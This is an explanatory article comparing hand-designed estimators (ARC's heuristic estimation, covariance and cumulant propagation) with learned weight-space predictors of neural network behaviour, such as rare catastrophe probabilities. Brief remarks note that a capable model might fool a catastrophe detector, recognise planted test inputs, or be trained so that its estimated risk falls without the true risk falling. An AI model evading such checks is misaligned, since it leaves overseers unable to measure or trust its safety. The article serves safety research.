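# Hand-designed versus learned estimators of neural network behaviour

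## What is being estimated, and what makes an estimator hand-designed or learned?

A neural network is a mathematical function whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers, called weights. Once training has set the weights, they determine the network's response to every possible input. They also determine quantities that describe the network as a whole, such as its average error or how often it will produce something dangerous. Computing such a quantity exactly would usually mean running the network on every input it could receive, so people estimate it instead. An estimator is any procedure that returns a best guess of the quantity without computing it exactly. A hand-designed estimator is an algorithm in which people have written every step. A learned estimator is a second model trained on many examples to output the guess directly. Most of the theory behind hand-designed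 estimators comes from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a research organisation that works on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what their developers intend.

### Network quantities and the limits of sampling

To express a question about a network's behaviour as a number, we need a distribution D over inputs x and a function f that runs the network on x and scores the result. The network quantity to estimate is the expectation E[f(x)], the average score over inputs drawn from D. A familiar example is average loss, which Wu (2025), in *Deduction-Projection Estimators for Understanding Neural Networks*, defines as the expectation of ‖f(x) − y‖² over labelled pairs (x, y), where f(x) is now the network's output and y is the correct label.

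The probability of a catastrophic output has the same form. In ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025), a model M maps an input x to an output, and a "catastrophe detector" C labels the output 1 if it is catastrophic and 0 if not. The probability of catastrophe is the average of C(M(x)) over inputs drawn from D. Building a good detector is itself a hard problem (ARC imagines a team of AI systems investigating each output, and concedes that a smarter model might fool them). But once M, C and D are fixed, the probability is a definite number, and the only obstacle to knowing it is the amount of computation required.

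The standard method is sampling, or Monte Carlo estimation, which is very hard to improve on for average loss. It draws N inputs at random from D, runs the network on each, and averages the scores. The expected squared error is the variance of the score divided by N, regardless of the network's internal structure.

Sampling works poorly for rare events. If an output has probability p, the chance of never seeing it in N runs is about e^(−Np). If p is one in a hundred million and N is a million, the tester sees nothing 99 times out of 100, just as if the network never produced the output. According to Wu, a sample of N inputs carries almost no information about behaviours much rarer than 1/N. Seeing no incidents in N runs does give an upper bound on the probability, roughly 3/N at 95% confidence, but after a million runs that bound still allows 3,000 incidents in a billion uses. *Formalizing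 the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022) gives an extreme case, in which telling a probability of 2⁻²⁵⁶ from one of 2⁻⁵¹² by sampling takes about 2²⁵⁶ runs.

Knowledge of structure can get around this. In an example from ARC, the detector fires only when three conditions all hold. Each holds with probability one in a million, and an analysis of the model shows that they are independent, so the probability that all three hold is 10⁻¹⁸. Sampling would need about 10¹⁸ runs to estimate this probability directly, while estimating the three conditions separately takes about three million. The multiplied estimate depends on the conditions being independent. If they always occurred together, the true probability would be 10⁻⁶, a trillion times higher than the estimate.

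Another worry is that a highly intelligent system may not fall for test inputs planted to tempt it into misbehaving, as ARC pointed out when it announced a contest for estimators in 2026. Drawing more samples would not solve this problem.

### The heuristic estimator

Mathematicians often hold firm opinions about statements that nobody can prove, and they can usually give reasons. Christiano and colleagues asked whether a program could reason this way by following explicit rules. They called the hypothetical program a heuristic estimator, and later work writes it as G(X | π₁, …, πₙ). Here X is a formal expression for a number, and each π is a heuristic argument, a piece of advice that points out some structure in X. The output is a best guess at the number given the advice so far.

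Wu illustrates this with the number of twin primes (pairs of primes that differ by 2) below 1,000. With no arguments, G might give every pair even odds and return 500. The first argument uses the prime number theorem, by which a number of this size is prime with probability about 1/ln 1000. No argument yet relates the primality of n to that of n + 2, so G treats the two as independent and multiplies their probabilities, which gives an estimate of 1000/(ln 1000)², or about 21. The presumption of independence is this default of treating quantities as uncorrelated until there is an argument to the contrary. The next argument is that if n is an odd prime then n + 2 is also odd, which doubles the estimate to 42. Another, about divisibility by 3, lowers it to about 31, compared with a true count of 35.

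G is modelled on a proof checker, a program that checks whether a purported proof of a statement is valid. Both programs should be fast, and neither does the hard work of finding the proof or the arguments. But a proof checker establishes nothing about a statement until it receives a valid proof, whereas G always returns a number, even with no arguments. Because a heuristic argument, unlike a proof, never settles a question for good, G takes a set of arguments and its estimate stays open to revision. G also lacks the proof checker's guarantee against error, and someone can push its estimate far from the truth by choosing which true arguments to supply.

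No such universal G exists. Christiano and colleagues list six properties it should have, such as that the estimate of a sum should equal the sum of the estimates, but they know of no estimator with all six. Wu therefore treats G as a goal and builds narrower estimators for particular kinds of network.

### A range of designs

The notation G(X | π) is useful even without a universal G, because it separates parts of an estimator that the labels "hand-designed" and "learned" conflate. An estimator has a rule for turning information into a number, and it may also take arguments or contain parameters fitted to data. A person or a training process can produce any of these.

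*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) uses cumulant propagation, which is at the hand-designed end of the range. The method carries statistics of the activations through a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a plain layered network, with random weights. It involves no training and takes no separate arguments as advice. Wu remarks that the designer of a specialised estimator like this has in effect hard-coded the advice into the rule.

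The amortized predictor is at the other end. To build one, researchers collect many networks, label each with the value of the network quantity, and train a model to predict that value from the network's weights. Training takes a lot of compute, but each later estimate takes only one run of the model. The predictor is called "amortized" because the training compute is spread over all later estimates.

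ARC's plan for trained networks seems to fall between hand-designed and learned. ARC wants a fixed estimator for each architecture, together with an "explaining algorithm" that builds up the explanation π as a network's weights change during training. The explanation could be as large as the network and just as unreadable to a human. In a 2026 comment on Matolcsi's *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, a sceptical account by a former ARC researcher, a current ARC researcher says that a network with a trillion parameters would come with a single learned explanation of roughly a trillion parameters.

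| Design | Estimation rule | Arguments | Fitted parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | hand-written | none | none |
| Cumulant propagation on random networks | hand-written | built into the rule | none |
| Hand-written rule with a fitted correction | mostly hand-written | built into the rule | some |
| ARC's plan for trained networks | hand-written | learned during training | none in the rule |
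| Amortized predictor | learned | none | the whole model |

Several of these designs compete in the 2026 contest. An entry receives the weights of a random network and must estimate its average activations within a fixed compute budget. AIcrowd, the platform that hosts the contest, allows sampling, analysis of the weights and hybrids of the two. ARC and AIcrowd's *WhestBench 2026* (2026) supplies networks paired with their average activations, which is the labelled data a learned estimator needs. These "ground truth" values are themselves approximations by sampling, according to AIcrowd's *Problem setup*. Contestants may train on such data beforehand, but AIcrowd warns in its *Townhall Summary & Recording* (2026) that a purely learned entry is less likely to win the prize for algorithmic contribution.

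### Deductive and inductive estimates

The table lists sampling as a hand-written method because every step is explicit, and Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that it meets their definition of a heuristic estimator. But sampling gives an inductive estimate, made by observing some cases and assuming that the rest are similar. Cumulant propagation gives a deductive estimate, which is derived from the structure of the computation and which ARC also calls "mechanistic".

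An example from Wu makes the difference concrete. Let C be a circuit that takes n bits and outputs 0 or 1, and let the unknown be its average output over all 2ⁿ inputs. With no arguments, a deductive estimator returns 1/2. Now someone evaluates C on 100 inputs and hands over the results y₁, …, y₁₀₀. Sampling returns their average. The deductive estimator returns

[½ · (2ⁿ − 100) + y₁ + … + y₁₀₀] / 2ⁿ,

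which uses the known values for the 100 inputs and keeps even odds for all the others. If n is 20 and all 100 results are 1, sampling returns 1 and the deductive estimator returns about 0.50005.

If C outputs 1 everywhere, sampling gets the right answer after 100 runs, while the deductive estimator has learned almost nothing. This makes the deductive answer seem perverse, but ARC accepts it. ARC conjectures that a circuit that always outputs 1 must do so for a reason, and that this reason has a short explanation. It holds that the estimate should change only when someone finds that explanation. Much of the case for the deductive estimator depends on this conjecture. Christiano and colleagues grant that a thousand consistent samples are more convincing than a heuristic argument, but they object that the samples do not show why the circuit behaves as it does. Sampling would give the same answer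 even if the circuit were cryptographically scrambled so that nobody could understand how it works.

Whether an estimator is inductive or deductive does not depend on whether it uses randomness. Wu notes that replacing the random inputs with pseudorandom ones makes sampling deterministic but leaves it just as inductive. Conversely, a deductive estimator may pick at random which parts of a computation to examine closely, according to Michael Winer of ARC in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026). But it may not extrapolate from them. Winer's working rule is never to assume that unseen input-output behaviour looks like the behaviour already seen "for any object", including the model, its components and anything complicated that one might construct from it. Under this rule, one may not infer a low average loss from a low loss on 100 random inputs, or a general correlation between two neurons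 from a correlation on 100 samples.

The motive for using deductive methods is distrust of the weights, which training has optimised to look good to people and, Winer adds, quite possibly to fool them. The outside world has not been optimised in that way, so Winer accepts using samples to learn how often users ask for homework help, as long as the analysis of the model itself stays deductive. Wu is a little more permissive and accepts numerical methods, even randomised ones, for a two-dimensional subproblem inside a larger deductive calculation, because two dimensions are few enough to cover thoroughly. Some disagreement like this is to be expected, since nobody has a formal definition of "deductive" or "mechanistic".

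### Why a trained predictor is inductive

Under Winer's rule, an amortized predictor is not deductive, even if it reads every weight of the network it is given. Suppose a predictor has trained on ten thousand networks and makes small errors on a thousand held-out ones. Anyone who relies on its output for the next network is assuming that this network resembles the earlier ones. This is the same inference as the one from 100 inputs to all inputs, with networks in place of inputs. The weights give the predictor more information, but the reason to believe its answer is still its past record. That record is weaker evidence if the new network is much larger, has learned from different data, or comes from a process that favoured networks with innocent-looking weights.

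Hand-designed estimators also rely on induction. The accuracy theorem for cumulant propagation in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* concerns the average over random weights as the network's width goes to infinity, so it doesn't guarantee accuracy on any particular trained network. Christiano and colleagues also say that they are trying to formalise a style of reasoning that appears to predict well in practice, which is an inductive reason to trust it. Hand-designed estimators still differ from learned ones in that a person can check and correct their individual approximations. Each approximation is a definite claim about the network at hand, such as that two activations are uncorrelated, whereas a predictor with millions of fitted parameters has no such list of claims.

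A learned estimator could still be deductive internally. In a footnote, Christiano and colleagues allow that a neural network trained to predict the truth of mathematical statements may eventually become a good heuristic estimator, but they say their goal is to understand what such a network learns rather than to describe how it learns it. If training did find a sound deductive procedure, the estimates would be as good as those of the same procedure written by hand. The only disadvantage would be that users could not tell that training had found it.

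How much that lack matters depends on the standard applied, and there are at least three. Interpretability is whether a person can follow how an estimate was produced. ARC's plan would do poorly by this standard despite its explicit rules, because ARC does not expect humans to be able to read the explanations. Adversarial robustness is whether the estimate stays accurate when a person or a training process selects networks that make it wrong. The plan that Winer describes creates this pressure, because developers would train a model until its estimated probability of catastrophe was acceptably small, and training can lower the estimate without lowering the probability. Trustworthiness is whether there are good grounds for believing an estimate that nobody can check, such as almost any estimate of a probability near 10⁻¹⁸.

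## How does a hand-designed estimator work, and how accurate is it?

The best-studied hand-designed estimators are propagation methods. They start with the distribution of the inputs and approximate the distribution of the activations (the values of the network's neurons) one layer at a time, without running any sampled inputs through the network. At the last layer, they return the mean of the output. Mean propagation tracks little more than each neuron's average. Covariance propagation also tracks how pairs of neurons vary together, and cumulant propagation extends this to larger groups.

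*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* traces the ideas behind its estimator back at least to Frey and Hinton, who in 1999 published formulas for the mean and variance of the output of several kinds of neuron given Gaussian inputs. ARC extended the method to arbitrarily high order and worked out how fast its error shrinks as a network gets wider.

### Covariance propagation step by step

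An MLP alternates between two operations. The first is an affine step, which replaces the vector of activations x with Ax + b, where A is a matrix of weights and b is a vector of constants. The second applies an activation function to each neuron separately. The function used here is usually the ReLU, which keeps positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero.

Covariance propagation summarises each layer by a mean vector μ and a covariance matrix Σ. The diagonal entries of Σ are the neurons' variances, and the entry Σⱼₖ is the covariance of neurons j and k. The affine step is easy because, for any distribution, the new mean is Aμ + b and the new covariance matrix is AΣAᵀ.

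The ReLU step is harder, and here the method assumes that the incoming values are Gaussian. For a neuron whose incoming value z has mean μ and standard deviation σ, write α = μ/σ. Then

E[ReLU(z)] = μΦ(α) + σφ(α)

E[ReLU(z)²] = (μ² + σ²)Φ(α) + μσφ(α)

where φ is the standard bell curve and Φ(α) is the area under it to the left of α. The first formula gives the neuron's new mean. Subtracting the square of that mean from the second gives its new variance.

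Covariances between two different neurons have no such simple formula in general. Wu describes two ways around this. One is to integrate numerically over the two neurons' joint distribution. The other is to apply the ReLU to a single neuron at a time and approximate afresh after each, which keeps every step analytic but degrades the approximation faster. ARC instead uses a series in powers of the incoming covariance:

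Cov[ReLU(zⱼ), ReLU(zₖ)] = Φ(αⱼ)Φ(αₖ)Σⱼₖ + terms in Σⱼₖ², Σⱼₖ³, …

Its covariance propagation keeps only the first term, so it multiplies the old covariance by each neuron's probability of being active, which is Φ(αⱼ) for neuron j.

After the ReLU, the activations are not Gaussian, because many of them are exactly zero. The method replaces their distribution with the Gaussian that has the same mean and covariance. This is the closest Gaussian by Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. Wu calls this replacement a projection, and calls any method a "deduction-projection estimator" if it alternates exact calculation with projection onto a simpler family of distributions. Without the projections, the answer would be exact, but the intermediate distributions would quickly become too complicated to handle.

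Mean propagation is a version that needs less compute. ARC's form of it records each neuron's mean and one average variance for the whole layer. It treats the neurons as uncorrelated, so it calculates the variance of a weighted sum as the average variance times the sum of the squared weights.

### A worked example

A network with two hidden neurons shows how much a single covariance can matter. Let x be standard normal, let h₁ = ReLU(x) and h₂ = ReLU(−x), and let the output be ReLU(h₁ − h₂). Each hidden neuron has a standard normal input, so α = 0. The formulas give each neuron a mean of 0.399 and a second moment of 0.5, so its variance is 0.5 − 0.399² = 0.341.

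If h₁ and h₂ are independent, their difference has mean 0 and variance 2 × 0.341 = 0.682. The ReLU of a Gaussian with that mean and variance has mean √0.682 × 0.399 = 0.329.

The presumption is wrong because both neurons depend on the same x. Whenever one is positive, the other is zero, so their product is always zero and their covariance is 0 − 0.399² = −0.159. Tracking this covariance raises the variance of the difference to 0.682 + 2 × 0.159 = 1, and the estimate to 0.399. This estimate is exact because h₁ − h₂ = x.

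ARC's one-term rule is less accurate here. The incoming covariance is −1 and each neuron is active half the time, so the rule gives −1 × ½ × ½ = −0.25, while the correct value is −0.159. The final estimate is 0.434. Its error is half that of the estimate that assumes independence, and in the opposite direction. The rule suits wide random networks, where the covariance between two different neurons is typically of order 1/√n for a width of n, so the higher powers of the covariance that the rule drops are small.

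### What higher orders add

The Gaussian assumption caused no error in that example, because h₁ − h₂ is Gaussian. It does cause an error if the output is ReLU(h₁ + h₂ − 1), which equals ReLU(|x| − 1) and has a true mean of 0.167. With the exact covariance, the method correctly computes the mean and variance of h₁ + h₂ − 1 as −0.202 and 0.363. But it then treats this lopsided distribution as Gaussian, so it estimates the output's mean as 0.153.

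The missing information is the skew, which the third cumulant κ₃ measures. Here κ₃ is 0.218, and including it adds a correction of −κ₃αφ(α)/(6σ²), about 0.013, which brings the estimate to 0.165. *A technique census of Phase 1*, a survey that a participant in ARC's estimation contest posted in August 2026, attributes several reports that such corrections make estimates worse to a sign error in the derivation. With the right sign and accurate cumulants, the correction improved the final estimate about tenfold.

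Cumulants generalise means and covariances, which are the cumulants of order one and two. The third-order cumulant of X, Y and Z is the part of E[XYZ] that their means and covariances don't account for. In a Gaussian, all cumulants of order three and above are zero, so these higher cumulants measure how a distribution departs from a Gaussian. Cumulant propagation tracks a layer's cumulants up to a chosen order K and treats nearly all higher ones as zero. This applies the presumption of independence to larger groups of neurons, but the truncated list of cumulants may not belong to any possible distribution.

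The method is well suited to wide random networks. Each neuron's input is a weighted sum of many activations, with independent weights, so by the central limit theorem its distribution approaches a Gaussian as the layer gets wider. The high-order cumulants therefore shrink, and dropping them causes less error.

For a network of width n, the affine step for cumulants of order K applies the weight matrix K times to a table with n^K entries. At width 256, the fourth-order table has about 4.3 billion entries, before any saving from symmetry. ARC found that when K is 3 or more, the estimator can store the highest-order table in a factorised form that is n times smaller and gives the same final estimate.

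| K | Tracked | Mean squared error | Operations, fastest version | Operations for sampling to match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | means, average variance | 1/n | n² | n³ |
| 2 | all covariances | 1/n² | n³ | n⁴ |
| 3 | three-way cumulants, one fourth-order total | 1/n³ | n³ | n⁵ |
| 4 | four-way cumulants | 1/n⁴ | n⁴ | n⁶ |

The entries show only how each quantity grows with width at a fixed depth. They leave out constants, which can be large, and the effect of depth, which is the method's main weakness.

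### Results on wide random networks

*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* proves two theorems about networks of fixed depth whose weights are independent Gaussians with variance 2/n. The algorithm receives the weights of one such network and estimates the network's average output over Gaussian inputs. Most theory of wide random networks instead fixes the input and averages over the weights. To reach a mean squared error of order ε², sampling needs about 1/ε² runs of roughly n² operations each, so it takes O(n²/ε²) time.

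By the first theorem, the basic form of cumulant propagation takes O(n²/ε²) time, the same as sampling. By the second, the factorised form takes only O(n/ε²), which is n times faster, provided that ε² is at most of order 1/n². The guarantee therefore covers only fairly demanding accuracy targets, for which sampling would need at least about n² runs. The saving looks larger at some orders in the table, but the theorem has to cover every target, including those slightly too demanding for one order, which require the full computation for the next. Both theorems require that ε shrink no faster than some fixed power of 1/n and that the activation function be a polynomial, which the ReLU is not. ARC expects that the proofs will extend to other functions with more work.

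The experiments used ReLU networks with widths from 4 to 256, 2 to 12 hidden layers and K from 1 to 4. For ground truth, ARC ran each network on 2³⁴ random inputs, about 17 billion, and averaged the errors over five random seeds. At width 256 with 2 hidden layers, the factorised versions had a mean squared error around 1,000 times lower than sampling for the same number of arithmetic operations. With 4 hidden layers, it was around 10 to 100 times lower. With 8, they began to do worse than sampling once K reached 4. Quasi-Monte Carlo, a form of sampling that spreads its inputs evenly, improved on plain sampling by a factor of only 1 to 10. ARC's method also outperformed sampling on rare events, and its results for two other common activation functions, GELU and tanh, resembled those for ReLU.

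Raising K takes more computation and can make the estimate worse in narrow, deep networks, because the extra terms are small only when the layers are wide.

ARC also used its theoretical analysis to design the algorithm. Terms can be dropped from the series for covariances because Σⱼₖ is small when j and k are different neurons. But a neuron's variance doesn't shrink with width, so for variances the dropped terms matter at any width. In the worked example, the one-term rule would give h₁ a variance of 0.25, but the correct value is 0.341. ARC therefore calculates such terms separately, by expanding powers of the activation function as well as the function itself. ARC also found that for odd K the algorithm must track one extra number from the next order up, which for K = 1 is the total variance of the layer.

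ARC removed these two adjustments to test whether they were necessary. Without them, the error stopped falling as width increased, and the method could no longer compete with sampling. An engineer who had tested only the obvious version of cumulant propagation could reasonably have abandoned the approach.

The comparisons count arithmetic operations and assume that the code avoids all redundant work on symmetric tables, but ARC's own code does some of this redundant work. In actual running time on a graphics processor, the method still beat sampling at 2 hidden layers, but generally by less. ARC attributes most of this difference to a small share of the operations that its code performs inefficiently, and thinks better engineering would eliminate it.

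### The problem of depth

The error of cumulant propagation grows with depth, because each layer starts from the previous layer's approximation. Sampling with the same number of runs is no less accurate for a deep network than for a shallow one. ARC conjectures that the mean squared error of cumulant propagation is at most a constant times (L/n)^K, where L is the number of hidden layers, and its measurements roughly fit this. At K = 4, doubling the depth would multiply the error by about 16, and the factorised version would need about four times the computation.

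The 2026 contest tested the method on much deeper networks. Phase 1 used random ReLU networks of width 256 with 32 layers, and a compute budget equal to roughly 65,000 runs of the network. AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* reports that the best-performing methods tended to be variations on sampling. One entrant in *A technique census of Phase 1* found that the advantage of ARC's K = 3 algorithm over sampling fell from a factor of 46 at depth 4 to 1.3 at depth 32, where the algorithm was also unstable. At depth 32, K = 4 ran out of memory on a machine with 122 gigabytes.

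The same entrant attributes this to the choice of random weights, which lets a small error in a layer's mean pass through the next layer at roughly its original size, so the errors of all 32 layers accumulate. Another entrant found that much of the error in covariance propagation was a consistent bias. Multiplying by a single fitted number, 0.992, cut the mean squared error to about a third. At this depth, that matched the accuracy of tracking the third cumulants, with one five-hundredth of the computation.

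*Variance reduction beats closure refinement*, another Phase 1 write-up, describes a team that began with covariance propagation and switched to sampling. Its final sampler, which pairs each random input x with its mirror image −x and adjusts the samples to have the right moments, scored 23 times better than the team's own analytic estimator. Other teams combined propagation with sampling. Some used propagation to find neurons that are almost always on or almost always off, so that they could focus their samples on the uncertain ones. One used it to calculate the mean of a quantity partway through the network, then corrected the sampler's final answer based on the difference between the sampled mean and the calculated one. This reduced the error by a factor of about 2.4 on networks that the team had not used for tuning.

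This evidence comes from the entrants who chose to publish. According to the census, the leaders had errors around a hundred times smaller than those of the best published method, and had not explained their methods by mid-August. AIcrowd's statement that sampling did best is therefore better evidence about the leading entries than the write-ups are.

For Phase 2, which closed on 17 October 2026, the organisers quadrupled the networks' width and halved their depth to make methods like cumulant propagation more competitive. *Complementary Errors Beat Either Branch* (2026) describes an entry that combines covariance propagation and sampling, with weights of 0.75 and 0.25. The mixture was more accurate than either method alone. This is plausible because propagation errs in a consistent direction while sampling errs at random, so averaging them can reduce the overall error when neither error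 dominates.

### The matching sampling principle

ARC attributes the failure at depth to this particular algorithm rather than to deductive estimation in general. It conjectures that every architecture has a deductive estimator at least as accurate as sampling for the same amount of computation, and calls this the matching sampling principle. "Architecture" here means any family of programs with adjustable parameters, such as neural networks.

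In a first version of the principle, which ARC set out in 2025, every architecture M has a mechanistic estimator G. For every setting θ of the parameters, there is an explanation π, at most about as long as θ, with which G runs, at every tolerance ε, in the time it would take to sample the network 1/ε² times. Its squared error is then at most ε² times the variance of the network's output, which is what 1/ε² samples would give on average.

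This version has a loophole, because π could state the answer. ARC closes it by giving the network a second input c, called the context. The estimator has to estimate the average output for a randomly chosen c, and its squared error, averaged over c, must match that of sampling. A short explanation can't list the answers for every context, so it has to convey something more general about how the network works.

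ARC's argument for the principle starts with a circuit that has 100 input bits. A crude analysis suggests that the circuit outputs 1 half the time, but the true rate is 49%. About 10,000 samples would reveal the difference. A deductive estimator would instead use an explanation of the difference. Perhaps different parts of the circuit reuse the same inputs, which creates correlations. The explanation can identify these correlations, and the estimator can account for them without running the circuit. Or perhaps only the first 10 bits affect the output, and the circuit returns 1 on 49% of their 1,024 combinations. The explanation can then identify those bits, and the estimator can check every combination. If it has time for only 512, it can check those and assume even odds for the rest, which is still slightly better than sampling.

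The last case is also why ARC asks only that an estimator match sampling. When a network's behaviour is partly a matter of chance, an estimator can't use the network's structure to avoid checking cases. ARC hopes that an estimator good enough to match sampling on every network would do much better than sampling on highly structured ones, such as trained networks.

ARC infers from this principle, for example, that it should be possible to estimate how often one chess-playing network beats another without having them play, by reasoning from the rules and each network's strategy. The evidence for the principle so far comes from random problems. Besides wide random MLPs, ARC says it has matched sampling in estimating the volume where randomly placed half-spaces overlap, the chance that a random assignment satisfies a random logical formula, and the permanent (a relative of the determinant) of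 a random matrix of 1s and −1s. For random MLPs, it is still an open question whether any deductive method can match sampling as depth increases, or at a fixed width as the error target shrinks to zero.

The principle would also be hard to refute, because if an estimator does badly, one can always say that a better explanation exists and nobody has found it. A more testable variant covers trained networks, which are the ones people want to understand, and allows ARC's explaining algorithm at most a constant multiple of the training compute to produce π.

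### Trained networks

The theorems assume random weights that are unrelated to one another, but training adjusts the weights jointly to reduce the loss. Covariance propagation can still be useful on trained networks. Fischer and colleagues used it in 2022 to train small models on tasks such as recognising handwritten digits.

One of ARC's own experiments involved some training. In distillation, a "student" network learns to reproduce the outputs of a "teacher". ARC took a random teacher of width 16 and a student of width 8, both with 4 hidden layers, and treated them as one larger network in which both halves receive the same input. Covariance propagation then gives the means, variances and covariance of a teacher output A and the matching student output B, and from these the expected squared difference:

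E[(A − B)²] = (E[A] − E[B])² + Var(A) + Var(B) − 2Cov(A, B).

ARC trained the student by gradient descent on this estimate and called the procedure mechanistic distillation. For comparison, it trained another student in the ordinary way on batches of 36 random inputs, which took about the same computation per step. After 256 steps, both methods had worked, but mechanistic distillation was slightly less efficient.

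ARC suggests two reasons. First, the student stops being a random network as it learns, so the estimates lose their guarantee. Second, sampling noise differs from batch to batch and tends to cancel out over many steps, whereas the bias of a deductive estimate can push the student in the same wrong direction each time. A lower error on any single estimate therefore doesn't necessarily lead to better training. The networks were also far narrower than the ones on which cumulant propagation does best, so the experiment shows that the method can train a network but provides little evidence of how well it would do at scale.

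ARC had already worked on a simpler trained case, a network with one very wide hidden layer in which training sets only the second layer of weights. It does not expect cumulant propagation to work there, because in the worst case the second layer can pick out exactly the patterns that appear in high-order cumulants, which the method discards. ARC instead approximates the network by a polynomial, takes the polynomial's coefficients as advice, and calculates the cumulants of the output from them. In 2025 it reported substantial progress but no complete solution, because the last step requires summing an infinite series efficiently.

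ARC's *AlgZoo*, a collection of trained networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters each, provides the clearest measure of the difficulty. ARC has worked mostly on a family of recurrent networks that read a sequence one number at a time and report the position of the second-largest number. The estimator must derive the network's accuracy from its weights.

The smallest network that ARC discusses has 10 parameters and takes two numbers as input. Its output is a piecewise linear function of them, so researchers could examine every piece by hand. They found that the network errs only in a thin wedge between its decision boundary and the line where the two numbers are equal. They calculated an error rate of about 1 in 13,000 from the angle of the wedge. This took a handful of operations, whereas sampling would have needed tens of thousands of runs. A network with 32 parameters and 98.5% accuracy had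 too many pieces for this approach to be satisfactory. The researchers used approximate symmetries in its weights to reduce the work enough to roughly match sampling.

The next network they studied closely has 432 parameters, reads ten numbers and is 95.3% accurate. They worked out what several of its 16 hidden neurons do. One approximately holds the largest number seen up to the step before last, and others compute maxima that leave out a single entry, which is a sensible way to find the second-largest number. They used this idea to build a network by hand, with 22 hidden neurons, that reaches 99%. But 11 of the trained network's neurons remained mostly unexplained, and the researchers had no way to account for the errors in their approximate descriptions of the rest. They could not turn these findings into a competitive estimate of the network's accuracy.

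Sampling is an easy way to do this, since running such a tiny network ten thousand times would give its accuracy to within about 0.2 percentage points. ARC has made it an open challenge to match that performance deductively, and says it would count success on most of the larger AlgZoo models as a major research breakthrough. ARC analysed these networks mostly by hand and describes that work as a warm-up for an automatic method, so the failure is not a direct test of cumulant propagation. It does show that researchers can understand many of a network's parts and still be far from a good estimate of what the whole network does.

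As of November 2026, ARC's blog listed no later result on trained networks, and none on transformers, the architecture behind current language models. Michael Winer of ARC mentions extending the MLP work to transformers as something outside academics might do. Winer also wrote in 2026 that ARC did not fully understand a single non-trivial example of a more basic task, finding structure in a network and using it, and that continued failure to produce one would be "a huge red flag".

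## How does a learned estimator work, and what can it predict?

ARC's researchers worked out what several neurons in a 432-parameter network do, but still had no competitive estimate of its accuracy. A learned estimator is trained on other networks for which the quantity it predicts is already known, so it does not require anyone to understand how the new network works.

Researchers usually measure the attribute they want to predict by running each network on many inputs, then train a predictor to estimate it from the weights. *The Reference Matters* (2026) writes the training set as N pairs (θ⁽ⁱ⁾, a⁽ⁱ⁾), where θ⁽ⁱ⁾ holds the weights of network i and a⁽ⁱ⁾ is its attribute. Some predictors also receive activations recorded while the network processes chosen inputs. Researchers call the field weight-space learning, and *A Survey of Weight Space Learning* (2026) lists model retrieval, editing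 and generation among its other uses.

A learned estimator usually receives no description of the input distribution D. Its training labels depend on D, so it can only estimate the quantity for the D used in labelling. If users start giving a network different inputs, the network's true error rate changes but the estimate stays the same. Covariance propagation, by contrast, starts from the mean and covariance of the inputs, so a user can change them.

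### Predicting accuracy from weights

Unterthiner, Keysers and colleagues (2020), in *Predicting Neural Network Accuracy from Weights*, trained about 120,000 small image classifiers, 30,000 on each of four standard datasets. All were convolutional networks with the same architecture and 4,970 weights. The researchers randomly chose the learning rate, initialisation, regularisation and other settings for each network. They labelled each network with its accuracy on test images, so the labels were themselves estimates from a finite sample.

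They then trained three kinds of predictor on 15,000 networks from each dataset and held back the rest. Their score was R², which is 1 minus the predictor's mean squared error divided by the variance of the labels. A predictor that always guesses the average scores 0, and a perfect one scores 1. The results for networks trained on CIFAR-10, a dataset of photographs of objects and animals, were:

| What the predictor received | Linear model | Boosted decision trees | Neural network |
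|---|---|---|---|
| All 4,970 weights | 0.662 | 0.970 | 0.954 |
| Last layer's weights only | 0.707 | 0.969 | 0.968 |
| 7 statistics of all the weights together | 0.186 | 0.914 | 0.897 |
| 56 statistics, taken layer by layer | 0.727 | 0.984 | 0.980 |

The 56 statistics are only means, variances and percentiles, yet they gave the best result for every kind of predictor. An R² of 0.984 means that the mean squared error is 1.6% of the variance in accuracy. If the accuracies had a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, the typical error would be about 1.3 points. For a network with 50% accuracy, testing it on about 1,600 images would give the same precision. Unterthiner and colleagues concede that testing on held-out images would be a very strong baseline. They wanted to find out what can be learned from trained weights, and saw the saving in computation as a minor advantage.

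Some of this accuracy probably comes from how varied the collection was. Many of the networks had hardly learned anything, and the most common accuracy on CIFAR-10 was around 10%, no better than guessing. Much of the predictor's score therefore comes from telling failed training runs from successful ones. The random settings also affect both the weights and the accuracy, so a predictor can do well by recognising training settings that tend to work, without extracting much about what the particular network computes.

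Near-duplicate networks can inflate such scores further, because a predictor could do well on a near-duplicate of a network it was trained on by memorising the answer. Networks that differ only in their random seed end up almost equally good, so Unterthiner and colleagues used each combination of settings only once. In an earlier collection by other researchers, with three seeds per combination, the quantity to predict varied about 100 times less between networks that differed only in their seed than across the whole collection.

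The evidence on unfamiliar networks is about how well predictors rank them. Predictors could rank networks trained on a dataset absent from the predictors' own training, and one predictor trained on the tiny networks ranked much larger ResNets (deep image classifiers with shortcut connections) "fairly well". This suggests that good training leaves some common traces in the weights. But a predictor can rank networks perfectly and still get their accuracies wrong, for example by predicting 60%, 70% and 80% when the true values are 90%, 95% and 99%. A correct ranking is enough to choose the best of several networks, but it can't establish that a failure rate is below a safety limit.

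The networks were also weak. The best reached 56% accuracy on a greyscale version of CIFAR-10, and the smallest convolutional networks that Unterthiner and colleagues knew to exceed 90% on CIFAR-10 had about 200 times as many weights.

### Why weights are an awkward input

It may seem odd that 56 summary statistics were more useful than the weights from which they came. One likely reason is that hidden neurons have no natural order. A network with one hidden layer and a single output computes

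f(x) = v₁·ReLU(w₁·x + b₁) + … + vₙ·ReLU(wₙ·x + bₙ),

where wⱼ and bⱼ are the incoming weights and bias of neuron j and vⱼ is its outgoing weight. Swapping two neurons, along with all their weights, only changes the order of the terms in the sum. The list of weights looks different, but the function is the same.

A layer of n neurons can be arranged in n! orders. The small classifiers have three layers of 16 filters, which can be reordered in the same way, so each network has about 10⁴⁰ equivalent versions. An ordinary predictor has to learn from examples that all these versions have the same label. Layer statistics avoid this problem because they do not depend on order, but they also discard which neuron connects to which.

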